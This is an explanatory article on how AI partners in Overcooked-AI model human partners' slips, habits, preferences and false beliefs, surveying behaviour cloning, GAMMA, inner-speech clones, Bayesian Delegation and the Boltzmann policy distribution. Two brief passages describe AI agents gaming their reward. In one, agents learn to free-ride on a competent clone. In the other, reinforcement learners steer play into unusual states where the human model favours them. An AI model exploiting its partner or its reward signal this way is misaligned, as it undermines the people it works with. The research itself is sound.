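# How AI Partners Infer Human Biases and Errors in Overcooked-Style Cooperative Tasks

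## What is Overcooked, and how do people go wrong in it?

Overcooked is a cooperative video game from Ghost Town Games (2016) in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes in a shared kitchen before time runs out. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a much simpler two-player version for studying how well an AI system can work with a person. The AI controls one chef, the person controls the other, and both get the same score. People make mistakes such as bumping into their partner, putting the wrong thing in a pot, chasing a goal that earns no points, or misreading what the other chef is about to do. Because the score depends on both players, the AI needs some idea of how its particular partner goes wrong in order to score well.

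Mistakes matter more in Overcooked than in a game like Go, and Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why. In the competitive game, the AI assumes that its opponent will always choose what is worst for the AI, so it makes the move that guarantees at least 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes that the person will help it reach the best joint outcome, worth 8 points, and moves accordingly. If the person blunders, both get 1 point, the worst result in the game. A partner's mistake therefore hurts both players, and it does the most harm when the other player was relying on it not happening.

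### One game, step by step

The kitchen is a small grid. The chefs walk on floor squares, and around the floor lie counters, pots, a serving counter, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. At every timestep each player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". What interacting does depends on the square the chef faces and on what the chef is holding. With empty hands at an onion dispenser, the chef picks up an onion. With an onion in hand at a pot, the chef drops it in. At a bare counter the chef puts down whatever she is carrying. The player instructions from HumanCompatibleAI, which hosts the benchmark's code, add that two chefs cannot stand on the same square. (This sounds trivial. In a narrow kitchen it isn't.)

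A soup takes three onions, which the players carry to a pot one at a time. When the third goes in, cooking starts automatically and lasts 20 timesteps. One of the players then fetches a dish, fills it from the pot and carries the soup to the serving counter. Each soup takes nine uses of the interact button, plus walking. Delivery gives both players 20 points, whoever did the work, and the pair starts on the next soup.

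Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, ran rounds of 400 timesteps in 80 seconds, so a timestep lasted a fifth of a second and a soup cooked in four seconds, or 20 timesteps. These settings vary between versions. In CoGrid's *Overcooked*, a later reimplementation, soups cook for 30 timesteps.

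None of the six actions sends a message, so an AI partner has to infer everything it learns about a person during a round from where she walks and what she picks up.

### The five original layouts

A layout is one kitchen map, and it determines how much the two players need each other and how much they get in each other's way. Carroll and colleagues designed five, and recent work such as *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still evaluates on all of them. In *Too many cooks* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues built a separate Overcooked-style kitchen for making salads and named three demands on a team, any of which a pair can fail to meet: splitting up jobs that one player can do alone, sharing a job that needs two, and keeping out of each other's way.

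The main challenge in Cramped Room is keeping out of the other player's way. Everything is close at hand in a single small space, and the players collide constantly unless each watches where the other is heading. Coordination Ring has the same problem on a loop. Players have to travel between the bottom left and top right corners, and two chefs who set off in opposite directions meet head-on. They need to agree on a direction without being able to discuss it.

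The Asymmetric Advantages map tests how well players divide the labour. Each player's position makes some jobs quick and others slow, so one may be well placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soups. If both players make whole soups by themselves, they can still deliver them, but more slowly than if each did the jobs that suit their position.

In Forced Coordination, the players stand in separate areas, so they can't collide, but neither can complete a soup alone. They have to keep handing items to each other, and if one player stops supplying what the other needs, the pair stops scoring. In Counter Circuit, each player can do everything alone by carrying onions the long way round, but it is faster to pass them across the central counter to a partner who puts them in the pot. Nothing on the screen suggests this method, and it only works if the partner picks up the onions.

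### Policies, partners and stand-ins

A policy is a rule, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Every player has one, including a player who has never thought about it. When a chef is holding an onion and facing a pot that contains two others, an expert's policy puts nearly all its probability on "interact". A distracted beginner's might put 0.7 on "interact" and spread the rest over standing still and wandering off.

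The return is the total reward collected over a game, so a pair that delivers seven soups has a return of 140. For training, most work uses an expected and slightly discounted version, which Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write as

$$J(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^{(A)}, a_t^{(H)})\right]$$

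Here $\pi_A$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_H$ the human's, $R$ is the reward at timestep $t$ (20 when a soup reaches the serving counter), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later points count for less. The return depends on both policies, so it isn't defined for an AI partner alone.

A best response is the policy that earns the highest return with a given partner, the $\pi_A$ that maximises $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ when $\pi_H$ stays fixed. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a simple example: a soup is ready, the AI predicts that the person will deliver it, and so the AI prepares onions for the next pot instead of going to get the same soup. If the person never delivers anything, the AI's best response is to deliver the soup itself, so the best response to an imperfect player can be quite different from how a perfect pair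 would play.

Self-play means training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. In Coordination Ring, two copies might learn to always go clockwise and so never collide. This is a convention, one of several equally good ways of dividing the work, and it works only if both players follow it. A person who walks counterclockwise isn't making a mistake, but the agent will block them throughout the round.

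Behaviour cloning trains a model on recordings of people to predict the action a person took in each situation. This is an ordinary classification problem, with the state of the kitchen as input and a probability for each of the six actions as output. If the recorded players tended to stand beside a cooking pot with a dish in hand, the clone will do the same, whether or not waiting was a good idea, because it doesn't model why they waited.

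A human proxy is a model, usually a behaviour-cloned one, that stands in for a person when researchers test partners. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in two and trained a clone on each half. One clone could be used to build the AI partner, and the other served only as the proxy. An experimenter can then run many rounds of Cramped Room without recruiting anyone, on the assumption that the proxy errs roughly as people do.

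### Four reasons for one spoiled soup

The original five kitchens contain only onions, which limits the ways a person can choose the wrong ingredient. Yu and colleagues added two layouts with tomatoes. In one, Distant Tomato, the orders are for three onions or three tomatoes, and a mixed soup is worthless.

Suppose a pot in a kitchen with those rules already holds two onions, and the human player adds a tomato. The pot is now full, so it starts cooking a soup that nobody can sell, and someone will have to waste a dish on emptying it. Why did she add the tomato?

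It may have been a slip, a one-off mistake that is little help in predicting what she will do next. She may have meant to take an onion but pressed the button while facing the wrong dispenser.

She may instead have made a systematic error, which is a departure from good play that she repeats. Suppose she habitually chooses an ingredient first and then heads for the nearest pot with room, without checking what is in it. She knows the rule about mixed soups and would admit that she had broken it, but she will break it again the next time the nearest pot with room holds the other ingredient.

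She may instead have a hidden preference, something she wants that the game's score does not reward. Yu and colleagues give the example of a person who dislikes onions and takes only tomatoes, even though tomato soup requires more walking in that kitchen. If she cares more about avoiding onions than about points, choosing tomatoes is not a mistake.

The last possibility is that she has a false belief about the kitchen, the task or her partner. She might think the pot contains tomatoes, that mixed soups score points, or that her partner is about to empty the pot. Any of these beliefs would make it reasonable to carry the tomato over.

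Players can form false beliefs in Overcooked even when the whole kitchen is on screen, because a player may not be looking at a pot when its contents change, and the display doesn't show what the other chef intends. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that Overcooked-AI is fully observable, so the difficulty comes from the partner's behaviour and not from hidden information. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) restricted the view instead. Their participants saw loose objects only within a half-circle in front of their chef, so a player could miss an object that her partner moved behind her chef.

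A soup can also be spoiled in the same way when nobody is at fault. The person might head for an empty pot with a tomato while the AI heads for it with an onion, and neither can tell in time what the other intends. Either plan would have produced a good soup if the other player had gone along with it. This is miscoordination, in which each player's action is sensible alone but the pair fails. It can also happen without tomatoes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mention two players who each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking, and a player who leaves onions on the middle counter for a teammate who may never move them to a pot.

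Miscoordination and human error often occur together. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when the person is standing near a finished soup and a dish dispenser, but the map makes her better placed than the AI to fill pots. Ideally, she would turn round and add an onion to the half-full pot while the AI delivered the soup. Instead, she is visibly about to pick up a dish. If the AI expects ideal play and carries on towards its own dish dispenser, both players go after the same soup and nobody fills the pot. Her choice is slightly inefficient, but the AI's wrong prediction causes most of the damage.

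### What "bias" means

Papers on this subject use "bias" to mean different things. Yu and colleagues use it chiefly for a hidden preference, which they represent as a reward function that only the human player can see. But their survey of earlier work also counts irrationality, risk aversion and short-sightedness as human biases, and in discussing AI partners they describe a strong bias towards onions, meaning only that those agents keep choosing onions. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) lists "consistent biases", along with muscle memory and limited computing power, among the causes of people's repeated deviations from the best play.

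Here, bias means any consistent departure from score-maximising play, whether it comes from a systematic error, a hidden preference or a false belief. This excludes one-off slips, and also miscoordination, which arises between the two players rather than from one of them.

### Why the cause matters

An AI partner should take a person's history into account, because people can repeat the same departure from good play. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter with three routes to work, who takes route A for four days even though route B is the shortest. A model that treats each deviation as an independent accident learns nothing from those four days and still predicts route B for the fifth with high confidence, whereas anyone who had watched her would expect route A.

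So a partner has to notice repetition. Repetition alone doesn't settle what to do, though, because a habit, a taste and a misunderstanding can all put a second tomato in the wrong pot. They come apart when something in the kitchen changes:

| Why she added the tomato | Her next trip | After she sees a mixed soup earn nothing | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: she hit the wrong dispenser | Probably an onion | No change, since she knew the rule | Clear the pot and carry on as before |
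| Systematic error: she doesn't check the pot | Another mismatch whenever the nearest open pot holds the other ingredient | Perhaps more care for a while, then the habit again | Fill half-full pots before she reaches them, or prompt her to look |
| Hidden preference: she avoids onions | A tomato | Still a tomato | Leave her a pot for tomato soup and help to fill it |
| False belief: she thinks mixed soups score | Whichever ingredient is handier | She matches the pot | Get the correct information to her |

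A player's behavior may not fit neatly into one row. A habit can persist after the false belief that started it is gone, and a player can both like tomatoes and be careless about pots. A single trip also can't rule out any row, because several intentions can produce the same action, as Wang and colleagues observe.

An AI partner that mistakes a slip for a preference will start a tomato pot just as the player comes back with an onion, and a second soup will be lost. Mistaking a false belief for a preference is harder to notice, because the AI simply keeps setting up tomato pots for a player who would gladly switch to onions if she knew the rule. Kolb and Feigh note that people who suspect a teammate has misunderstood the situation either change their own plans or say something. An AI chef in the standard game has six actions and no way to speak, so it can only change its plans.

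## What does an AI partner gain from copying human play?

An AI chef that cannot speak has to fit its plans around the person's, so it needs to predict what they will do next. Recordings of people playing are the most direct source of such predictions. Carroll and colleagues used them to build a model of a typical player, then trained an AI partner to play alongside that model. With real people, this partner scored higher overall than partners that had practised only with other AI agents. In simulation, an agent that only imitated the recorded players usually scored lower than the one trained to complement them.

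### From recorded games to a human model

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people playing each layout for about 1,200 timesteps. For each layout, they kept between 12 games (Forced Coordination) and 17 games (Asymmetric Advantages), or roughly 18,000 timesteps. They discarded unfinished games and games in which the pair scored lower than one person could have scored alone, which in Cramped Room meant fewer than 11 soups. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it means that no model learned from the pairs who played worst.

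Both clones, the one used to train partners and the held-out proxy, are small neural networks. Their input is 64 numbers that describe the kitchen from one player's position, including the locations of the other chef and the nearest onion, dish and half-full pot. The researchers chose these inputs by hand so that the networks could generalise from so few games. None of them describes what the player did earlier.

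Most clones playing with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### Partners with and without human data

Carroll and colleagues trained their main agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward. One agent learned in self-play. Another, the population-trained agent, practised in a group of three, and the training procedure periodically replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest. The human-aware agent practised with the clone. Because the clone's policy stays fixed, the learner can treat the clone as part of the environment, and training approximates a best response to it.

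On most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well, because it could collect the shared reward while the clone did the work. So on every layout except Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone, the human-aware agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone.

In simulation, every agent played 400-timestep games with the held-out proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match the plain clone. The human-aware agent did better than both and came closer to the score of a "gold standard" agent that had trained with the proxy itself. Even the gold standard scored lower with the proxy than two self-play agents did together, because the proxy's weaknesses limit the score it can reach with any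 partner.

Then 60 people played all five layouts, each with one of the three agents. The human-aware agent beat both of the others on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the remaining two. It did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it even outscored pairs of people. From the other starting position, training had gone poorly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clone it trained with was a poor model of people.

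Across all layouts, the human-aware agent had a statistically significant advantage over both rivals after the researchers excluded 41 games. Some were broken recordings, and in others the participant hardly tried to cook and seemed to be testing the AI, for instance by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). Wanting to test the AI rather than make soup is a hidden preference, so the exclusion also removed one kind of biased partner.

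### A deadlock at the top pot

The kitchen in Asymmetric Advantages has two pots. During training, the self-play agents settled on using only the top one, but people use both. When one of these agents plays with a person, it can therefore keep waiting for its partner to deliver the soup in the top pot, even though the person has decided to fill the bottom one.

Waiting worked well in training because a copy of the agent always came for the soup. The bottom pot was hardly ever half full, so the agent had little chance to learn how to handle that situation. This is distributional shift, in which a system meets a different mix of situations from the one it trained on. A more skilled person who liked the bottom pot would get stuck in the same way.

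The human-aware agent learned to use both pots. In Coordination Ring, it learned to take the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect a soup, even if a person stood in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to go whichever way the person had chosen. The self-play agent kept colliding with people until they gave way.

People give way to the agent, which may be why the gap between the agents was smaller with real players than with the proxy. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always takes a finished soup right and then down, and participants learned to keep clear of the top right corner. The clone can't learn during a game, so training with it doesn't teach an agent that people adapt.

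The clone's randomness may also have helped more than its resemblance to human play. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposes the learner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, since population training should also add variety but had the same problem. However, their population was three networks of identical design, which is a weak test of variety, and the researchers conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

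### How a clone absorbs errors, and where it breaks

Behaviour cloning adjusts the clone's policy $\hat{\pi}_H$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss on $N$ recorded choices:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{\pi}_H(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities in each situation match how often players chose each action there. If players put the wrong ingredient into a half-full pot on one trip in five, a well-fitted clone will do it with probability 0.2. Conveniently, nobody has to list the errors in advance or even notice them. However, the data record the same action whether it came from a slip, a habit, a preference or a false belief.

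Averaging over players also hides individual habits. Suppose ten people play in a kitchen with tomatoes, and two of them always add a tomato to the onion pot while the other eight never do. A clone trained on all ten, with no record of earlier trips, adds a tomato with probability 0.2 each time. Over five trips, a player drawn from the real group has an 80% chance of adding none and a 20% chance of adding five. For the clone, the chances are about 33% and 0.03%, and it most often adds one or two, which no one in the group does. An AI partner trained with this clone therefore gets no evidence that one misplaced tomato predicts another. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution is meant to fix this by inferring a player's habits during the game.

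Clones are also unreliable in situations that the recorded pairs never encountered. Some repeated one action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same place. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because, as Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, an agent seeking reward has an incentive to steer the game into unusual states where the human model behaves in ways that increase the agent's reward, whether or not people would.

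Even small errors in a human model can cause a planning agent to fail. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that chose its moves using a clone's predictions. It did well when it planned with the same clone it played with. When it planned with the training clone but played with the proxy, the two often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game, even though both clones came from the same pool of players. All the agents in the planning tests were deterministic, so no random move could break a loop. The researchers suggested recording people playing with the trained agent and then retraining the clone on those games, which would fill some of the gaps but require more human data.

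### Starting from competent play

Yang and colleagues got more out of scarce recordings of human play by changing the clone's initial weights. A neural network normally starts with random weights and gives every action a similar probability, which amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data shows otherwise. People usually play much better than that, so the researchers first trained a self-play agent on about 1.5 million small, randomly generated kitchens, copied its weights into the human model, and then trained that model on recorded play. Training on the recordings can then focus on how people differ from a competent player instead of on basics such as what a pot is for.

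The test used a simulated human instead of real participants. It produced 32,000 timesteps of play across 40 kitchens, and recordings of real people were used only to set how often it waited. The plain clone, without the head start, delivered no soup in any of the five test kitchens because it waited too often. Overcooked-AI runs fast, and people stand still for around half of their timesteps, so a clone can easily reduce its loss by predicting "wait" too often. The clone with the head start delivered soups at a rate much closer to the simulated human's. Yet its loss on unseen games was slightly worse, at 1.70 against the plain clone's 1.60, so a model's accuracy in predicting single actions can be a poor guide to whether it plays like a person.

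AI partners trained against the improved models scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. Partners trained against the plain clone did worse than self-play agents, so training with a bad enough human model is worse than assuming that the person plays perfectly.

We can learn little about bias from these results, because the simulated human had hardly any. It always chose the quickest next task and headed for it, and its only fault was waiting. Preliminary trials with two noisier versions gave similar results, but random noise isn't the same as a habit or a false belief. The head start may even hurt when the partner has such a habit or belief. In situations the recordings don't cover, the model will tend to predict competent play rather than errors, and the AI partner has no other warning of errors there.

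### Giving each simulated partner a style

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, addressed the averaging problem. Their method, GAMMA, summarises each player's style in a latent variable $z$, a list of 16 numbers whose meaning nobody sets by hand. An encoder reads a recording $\tau$ and estimates $z$. A decoder takes $z$ and the player's moves so far, and predicts the next action. The two networks train together to maximise

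$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of what the player did. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises estimates of $z$ that are far from a standard normal distribution, so that a random $z$ drawn from that distribution can produce a plausible player.

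In the tomato example, $z$ could take one value for the two people who always add tomatoes and another for the eight who never do. Each training game uses one new draw of $z$ throughout, so the AI partner practises each time with a simulated partner that has different but stable habits, possibly in a mixture that no recorded player showed. The AI partner's network keeps a memory of the game so far, so it can learn to respond to a habit once it has seen one.

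Human recordings alone may be too few to teach the model much about style. Liang and colleagues therefore first trained it on 100,000 games between simulated agents, then fine-tuned it on human games and sampled $z$ from around the average human value. They report 20 to 50 recorded human games per layout, but for one layout their appendices list 38 games in one place and 11 available for training in another.

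They tested the partners with 80 people recruited online, in one-minute games on Counter Circuit and on a new layout, Multi-strategy Counter, where a wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The average scores for the main comparisons were:

| What the AI partner trained with | Human recordings used | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary behaviour clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
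| GAMMA partners learned from human games only | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| A pool of simulated agents | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA partners learned from that pool | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| GAMMA partners learned from that pool and adapted to human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Combining simulated and human data gave the highest scores on both layouts. But its lead over the clone-trained partner on Multi-strategy Counter wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.426), a good result for the 2019 method on the harder layout. With human games only, modelling styles helped on Counter Circuit but not on Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues claim gains of 60% and 43% over the best competing methods, but the scores in their table give gains of about 20% and 9%.

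Participants tended to prefer the partners that seemed to adapt. One participant started putting onions on the counter to save walking, saw the AI do the same, and said "it learned about my behavior". But the AI hadn't explicitly identified a style, because the finished partner doesn't estimate $z$ for the person it is playing with. When Liang and colleagues gave it such an estimate in a preliminary experiment, it learned faster at first and then got worse with further training. The estimate wouldn't explain an error either, since the same 16 numbers have to represent skill, reaction speed, tastes and misunderstandings.

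### Steering a clone with simulated inner speech

A list of numbers is hard to read and hard to control. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, used language to describe players instead. In their method, MIMIC, a vision-language model (a model that processes both images and text, here GPT-4o) looks at eight animated recordings at a time and writes a first-person thought for each that sets its player apart from the others. A second model converts every thought into a vector $m$. A generator then learns to produce a suitable $m$ from recent images of the game, and the clone learns to choose actions with $m$ as an extra input:

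$$p(a \mid s) = \int p(a \mid s, m)\, p(m \mid s)\, dm$$

During an Overcooked game, the generator updates $m$, the clone's "thought", every 50 to 200 timesteps, depending on the layout. The clone acts on the same thought between updates, so its behaviour can stay consistent for a while. Two clones in the same situation can behave differently because their thoughts differ.

A designer can also write the first thought herself. In a kitchen, this might let her create a simulated partner that hoards dishes or never looks in the pot, and train an AI with it without first finding a person who plays that way. Trivedi and colleagues demonstrated this steering only on robot tasks, such as sorting coloured blocks.

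Their Overcooked tests used the 2019 recordings and no new human data. The clones played with a human proxy, not people. In Cramped Room, adding inner speech raised the average score from 115.8 to 151.8, close to the 155–160 that Trivedi and colleagues report for the 2019 gold-standard agent. The gains were smaller in Coordination Ring (113.0 to 121.0) and Asymmetric Advantages (215.8 to 227.6).

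A clone can score higher without copying people more closely. Trivedi and colleagues also measured how far each clone's mix of actions was from the mix in the recordings. Inner speech reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.10 in Asymmetric Advantages but increased it by 0.01 in the other two layouts. In Cramped Room, the clone with inner speech delivered more soup even though its mix of actions was no closer to the players', so it may have copied their competence better than their mistakes. The wording of the thoughts may also explain only part of the benefit. On one robot task, a clone given random vectors in place of inner speech still did better than the plain clone, though it improved less than with the real method.

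The thoughts are also guesses, because GPT-4o saw only the players' movements and nobody asked the players what they were thinking. During a game in Cramped Room, Trivedi and colleagues checked four times which written thought was closest to the clone's current vector. Each time it was the same one, about quickly grabbing onions and "prioritizing speed over precision". That thought might describe a player who puts the wrong ingredient in a pot, but it would fit her equally well whether she was careless, disliked the right ingredient or had misunderstood the order.

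## How can a partner infer repeated errors during a game?

An AI chef can learn what people usually do from a model that imitates past players, but its current partner may consistently do something else. To detect this, the AI has to watch her and revise its predictions during the game. In Overcooked, it may have only a minute or so to do that.

What an AI partner can learn from a player's mistakes depends on how it models them. The standard model treats each mistake as independent, so the AI learns nothing when a player repeats one. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that each player has one overall way of playing, which the AI can infer from the player's moves. Their model predicted the moves of recorded players nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human players, without training on any recordings. It is much less certain that their model makes the AI a better partner.

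### Inferring what the partner is doing

Wang and colleagues tackled a simpler problem, which is working out what job the partner is on. In their salad kitchen, a recipe breaks down into subtasks such as chopping the tomato and putting it on a plate. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, lists every way the available subtasks could fall to the players, including both players sharing one, and gives each allocation $g$ a probability. It starts by favouring allocations that the players could finish quickly, then updates on the actions it observes:

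$$P(g \mid \text{history}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g), \qquad P(a_t \mid s_t, g) \propto \prod_i \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g_i}(s_t, a_t^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $Q_{g_i}$ measures how good player $i$'s action is for the subtask that $g$ assigns to that player, mostly in timesteps saved. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the agent expects others to stick to the best action. Wang and colleagues used 1.3, so an action that saves a timestep is about 3.7 times as likely as one that doesn't. If a chef with a chopped tomato takes a few steps towards the plates, "plate the tomato" soon becomes the most probable subtask, and her partner can plan accordingly.

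Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, two agents using this method finished in 35.3 timesteps on average. Agents that started with the same guesses but never updated them took 37.6, and agents that ignored their partner took 71.1. Agents that tracked their partner's subtask and avoided it, but could never share one, took 71.6. So most of the improvement came from being able to plan a shared subtask, such as passing food across a counter, and updating on the partner's actions added only a little. Updating mattered more in teams of three (34.5 timesteps with it, 41.3 without), where more plans can conflict.

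No person played with these agents, but Wang and colleagues asked 45 people to watch six scenes of two agents cooking and rate how likely each agent was to be doing each job. Bayesian Delegation came closer to these ratings than the alternatives did, although the researchers had tuned $\beta$ to the same ratings.

The method has two problems when used to find errors. First, every subtask is a sensible step in the recipe, and the agent models its partner as carrying it out competently, apart from some random deviation. There is no subtask for "put a tomato in the onion pot", so the agent would have to interpret that action as either a sensible subtask or noise. Second, the agent resets its probabilities whenever a subtask is finished or a new one becomes available, so anything it might have learned about a partner's habits is lost by the next dish.

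Related methods also infer what a partner is trying to do, but not how they tend to get it wrong. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent that identifies its teammates' task from a library of possible ones, even when it can't see their actions and has only a limited view of the kitchen. To work out what to expect from each task, the agent assumes that its teammates play optimally. *Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021) describes agents designed to be fast enough for real-time play. They infer a partner's goals and intentions and use these guesses to adjust their own plans. Their team performance was comparable to that of more elaborate methods, with much less computation.

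### Why the standard model can't learn a habit

The $\beta$ in Bayesian Delegation comes from Boltzmann rationality, the most common way of allowing for imperfect people. The idea is that people choose better options exponentially more often. For a trajectory $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, Laidlaw and Dragan write it as

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

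When $\beta$ is zero, the person acts at random. As it grows, she gets closer to perfect play.

The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product. One part of the product covers what has already happened and the rest covers what is still to come, so once the AI knows the current state, the past cancels out of the prediction:

$$p(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ on the right is fixed before the game starts. The person's earlier actions can matter by changing the kitchen, such as by leaving an onion on a counter, but they carry no information about her.

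Suppose a chef can take a short way to the pot, worth 10, or a long way, worth 9, and $\beta$ is 1. The probability of the long way is

$$\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{10}} \approx 0.27$$

It is 0.27 on her first trip. If she takes the long way four times in a row, it is 0.27 on her fifth.

Estimating $\beta$ from her play instead of fixing it in advance doesn't help much, because the probability that she takes the long way is $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is at most one half for any $\beta$ of zero or more. After forty long trips, the AI could conclude only that she chooses at random, even though her behavior is highly predictable. The AI could instead revise the reward and conclude that she likes the long way. This avoids the cancellation, which holds only if the AI already knows what she wants, but the AI then has the harder problem of telling a mistake from a preference.

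Boltzmann rationality can also go wrong even in a single choice, when some of the options are nearly identical. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the formula from a short set of axioms and warns against using it where correlated actions break one of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the kitchen, adding a second long way that is nearly identical to the first would raise the predicted probability of a detour from 0.27 to 0.42, although nothing about the chef has changed.

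### Choosing a way of playing

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential but apply it to something else. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, the person chooses a whole policy:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. Under the old model, she makes a new random choice at every step. Under this one, she draws a policy once and plays by it for the whole game, so each action is evidence about which policy she drew. To predict the next action, the AI averages over all policies, giving more weight to those that fit what she has done so far:

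$$p(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, d\pi$$

The route example shows how much difference this makes. To keep the arithmetic short, allow only two policies. A "short-way" player takes the short way on 90% of trips, for an average of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 9 = 9.9$ per trip. A "long-way" player takes the long way on 90% of trips and averages 9.1. With $\beta$ at 1, and counting the return of a single trip, the starting probability that she is a long-way player is

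$$\frac{e^{9.1}}{e^{9.1}+e^{9.9}} \approx 0.31$$

The chance that her first trip is long is then $0.31 \times 0.9 + 0.69 \times 0.1 \approx 0.35$. A long trip is nine times as likely from a long-way player as from a short-way player, so each one she takes multiplies the odds that she is a long-way player by nine.

| Long trips seen so far | Boltzmann rationality: next trip is long | Probability that she is a long-way player | Policy distribution: next trip is long |
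|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.27 | Over 0.99 | 0.90 |

The prediction stops at 0.90 because even a long-way player sometimes takes the short way. Allowing for these exceptions also keeps a single slip from changing the prediction much. If her fifth trip is a short one, the prediction for her sixth stays at about 0.90, because the four long trips before it outweigh one exception.

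A real game would be harder for the model than this example, because the formula uses the return of the whole policy, so small losses add up. If the chef makes 20 trips, and they all count equally, the long-way policy loses 16 points instead of 0.8, and its starting probability drops to about one in nine million. She would have to take the long way eight times before the AI assigned a probability above 50% to her being a long-way player. In general, the model needs more evidence to infer habits that lose more points, which are the ones a partner most needs to know about. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model, like Boltzmann rationality, may do badly with someone who plays very badly.

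### From two policies to a kitchen

An Overcooked kitchen has too many possible policies to list, because each one specifies probabilities for six actions in every possible state of the game. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore use a neural network that takes the current state and a latent vector $z$ of random numbers, and outputs the six probabilities. Each $z$ gives a different policy, as in Liang and colleagues' later GAMMA method. GAMMA learns its playing styles from recorded games, whereas training Laidlaw and Dragan's network needs only the game's rules and reward.

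In a small test, Laidlaw and Dragan gave the network a $z$ of just two numbers and had an agent carry apples from a tree, around an obstacle, to a basket in a grid. After training, one number determined which way the agent went around the obstacle to reach the tree, and the other determined which way it came back. For Overcooked, they used 1,000 numbers.

Training such a network on reward alone would ruin it. The network could ignore $z$ and always produce the single best policy, leaving the AI with no habits to choose between. The researchers prevent this with a second network, the discriminator, which looks at ten state-action pairs from a policy and judges whether the policy came from the first network or from a reference distribution of random policies. The more recognisable a policy is as the first network's work, the higher its score $d(\pi)$, and the first network trains to maximise

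$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\beta J(\pi_z) - d(\pi_z)\big]$$

The first term pushes the policies towards good play, and the second pushes them to stay as varied as the reference distribution, because a narrower range of policies would be easy to distinguish from it. In theory, with an ideal discriminator, the Boltzmann policy distribution is the best trade-off between the two.

The reference distribution has a parameter, $\alpha$, that sets how consistent people are assumed to be. At low values, a player nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, so her past actions help predict her future ones. They are less useful at high values because she varies her actions more. Laidlaw and Dragan used $\alpha = 0.2$, which predicted real players better than $\alpha = 1$ on every layout they tried. This is some of the most direct evidence that people in Overcooked repeat their own past actions.

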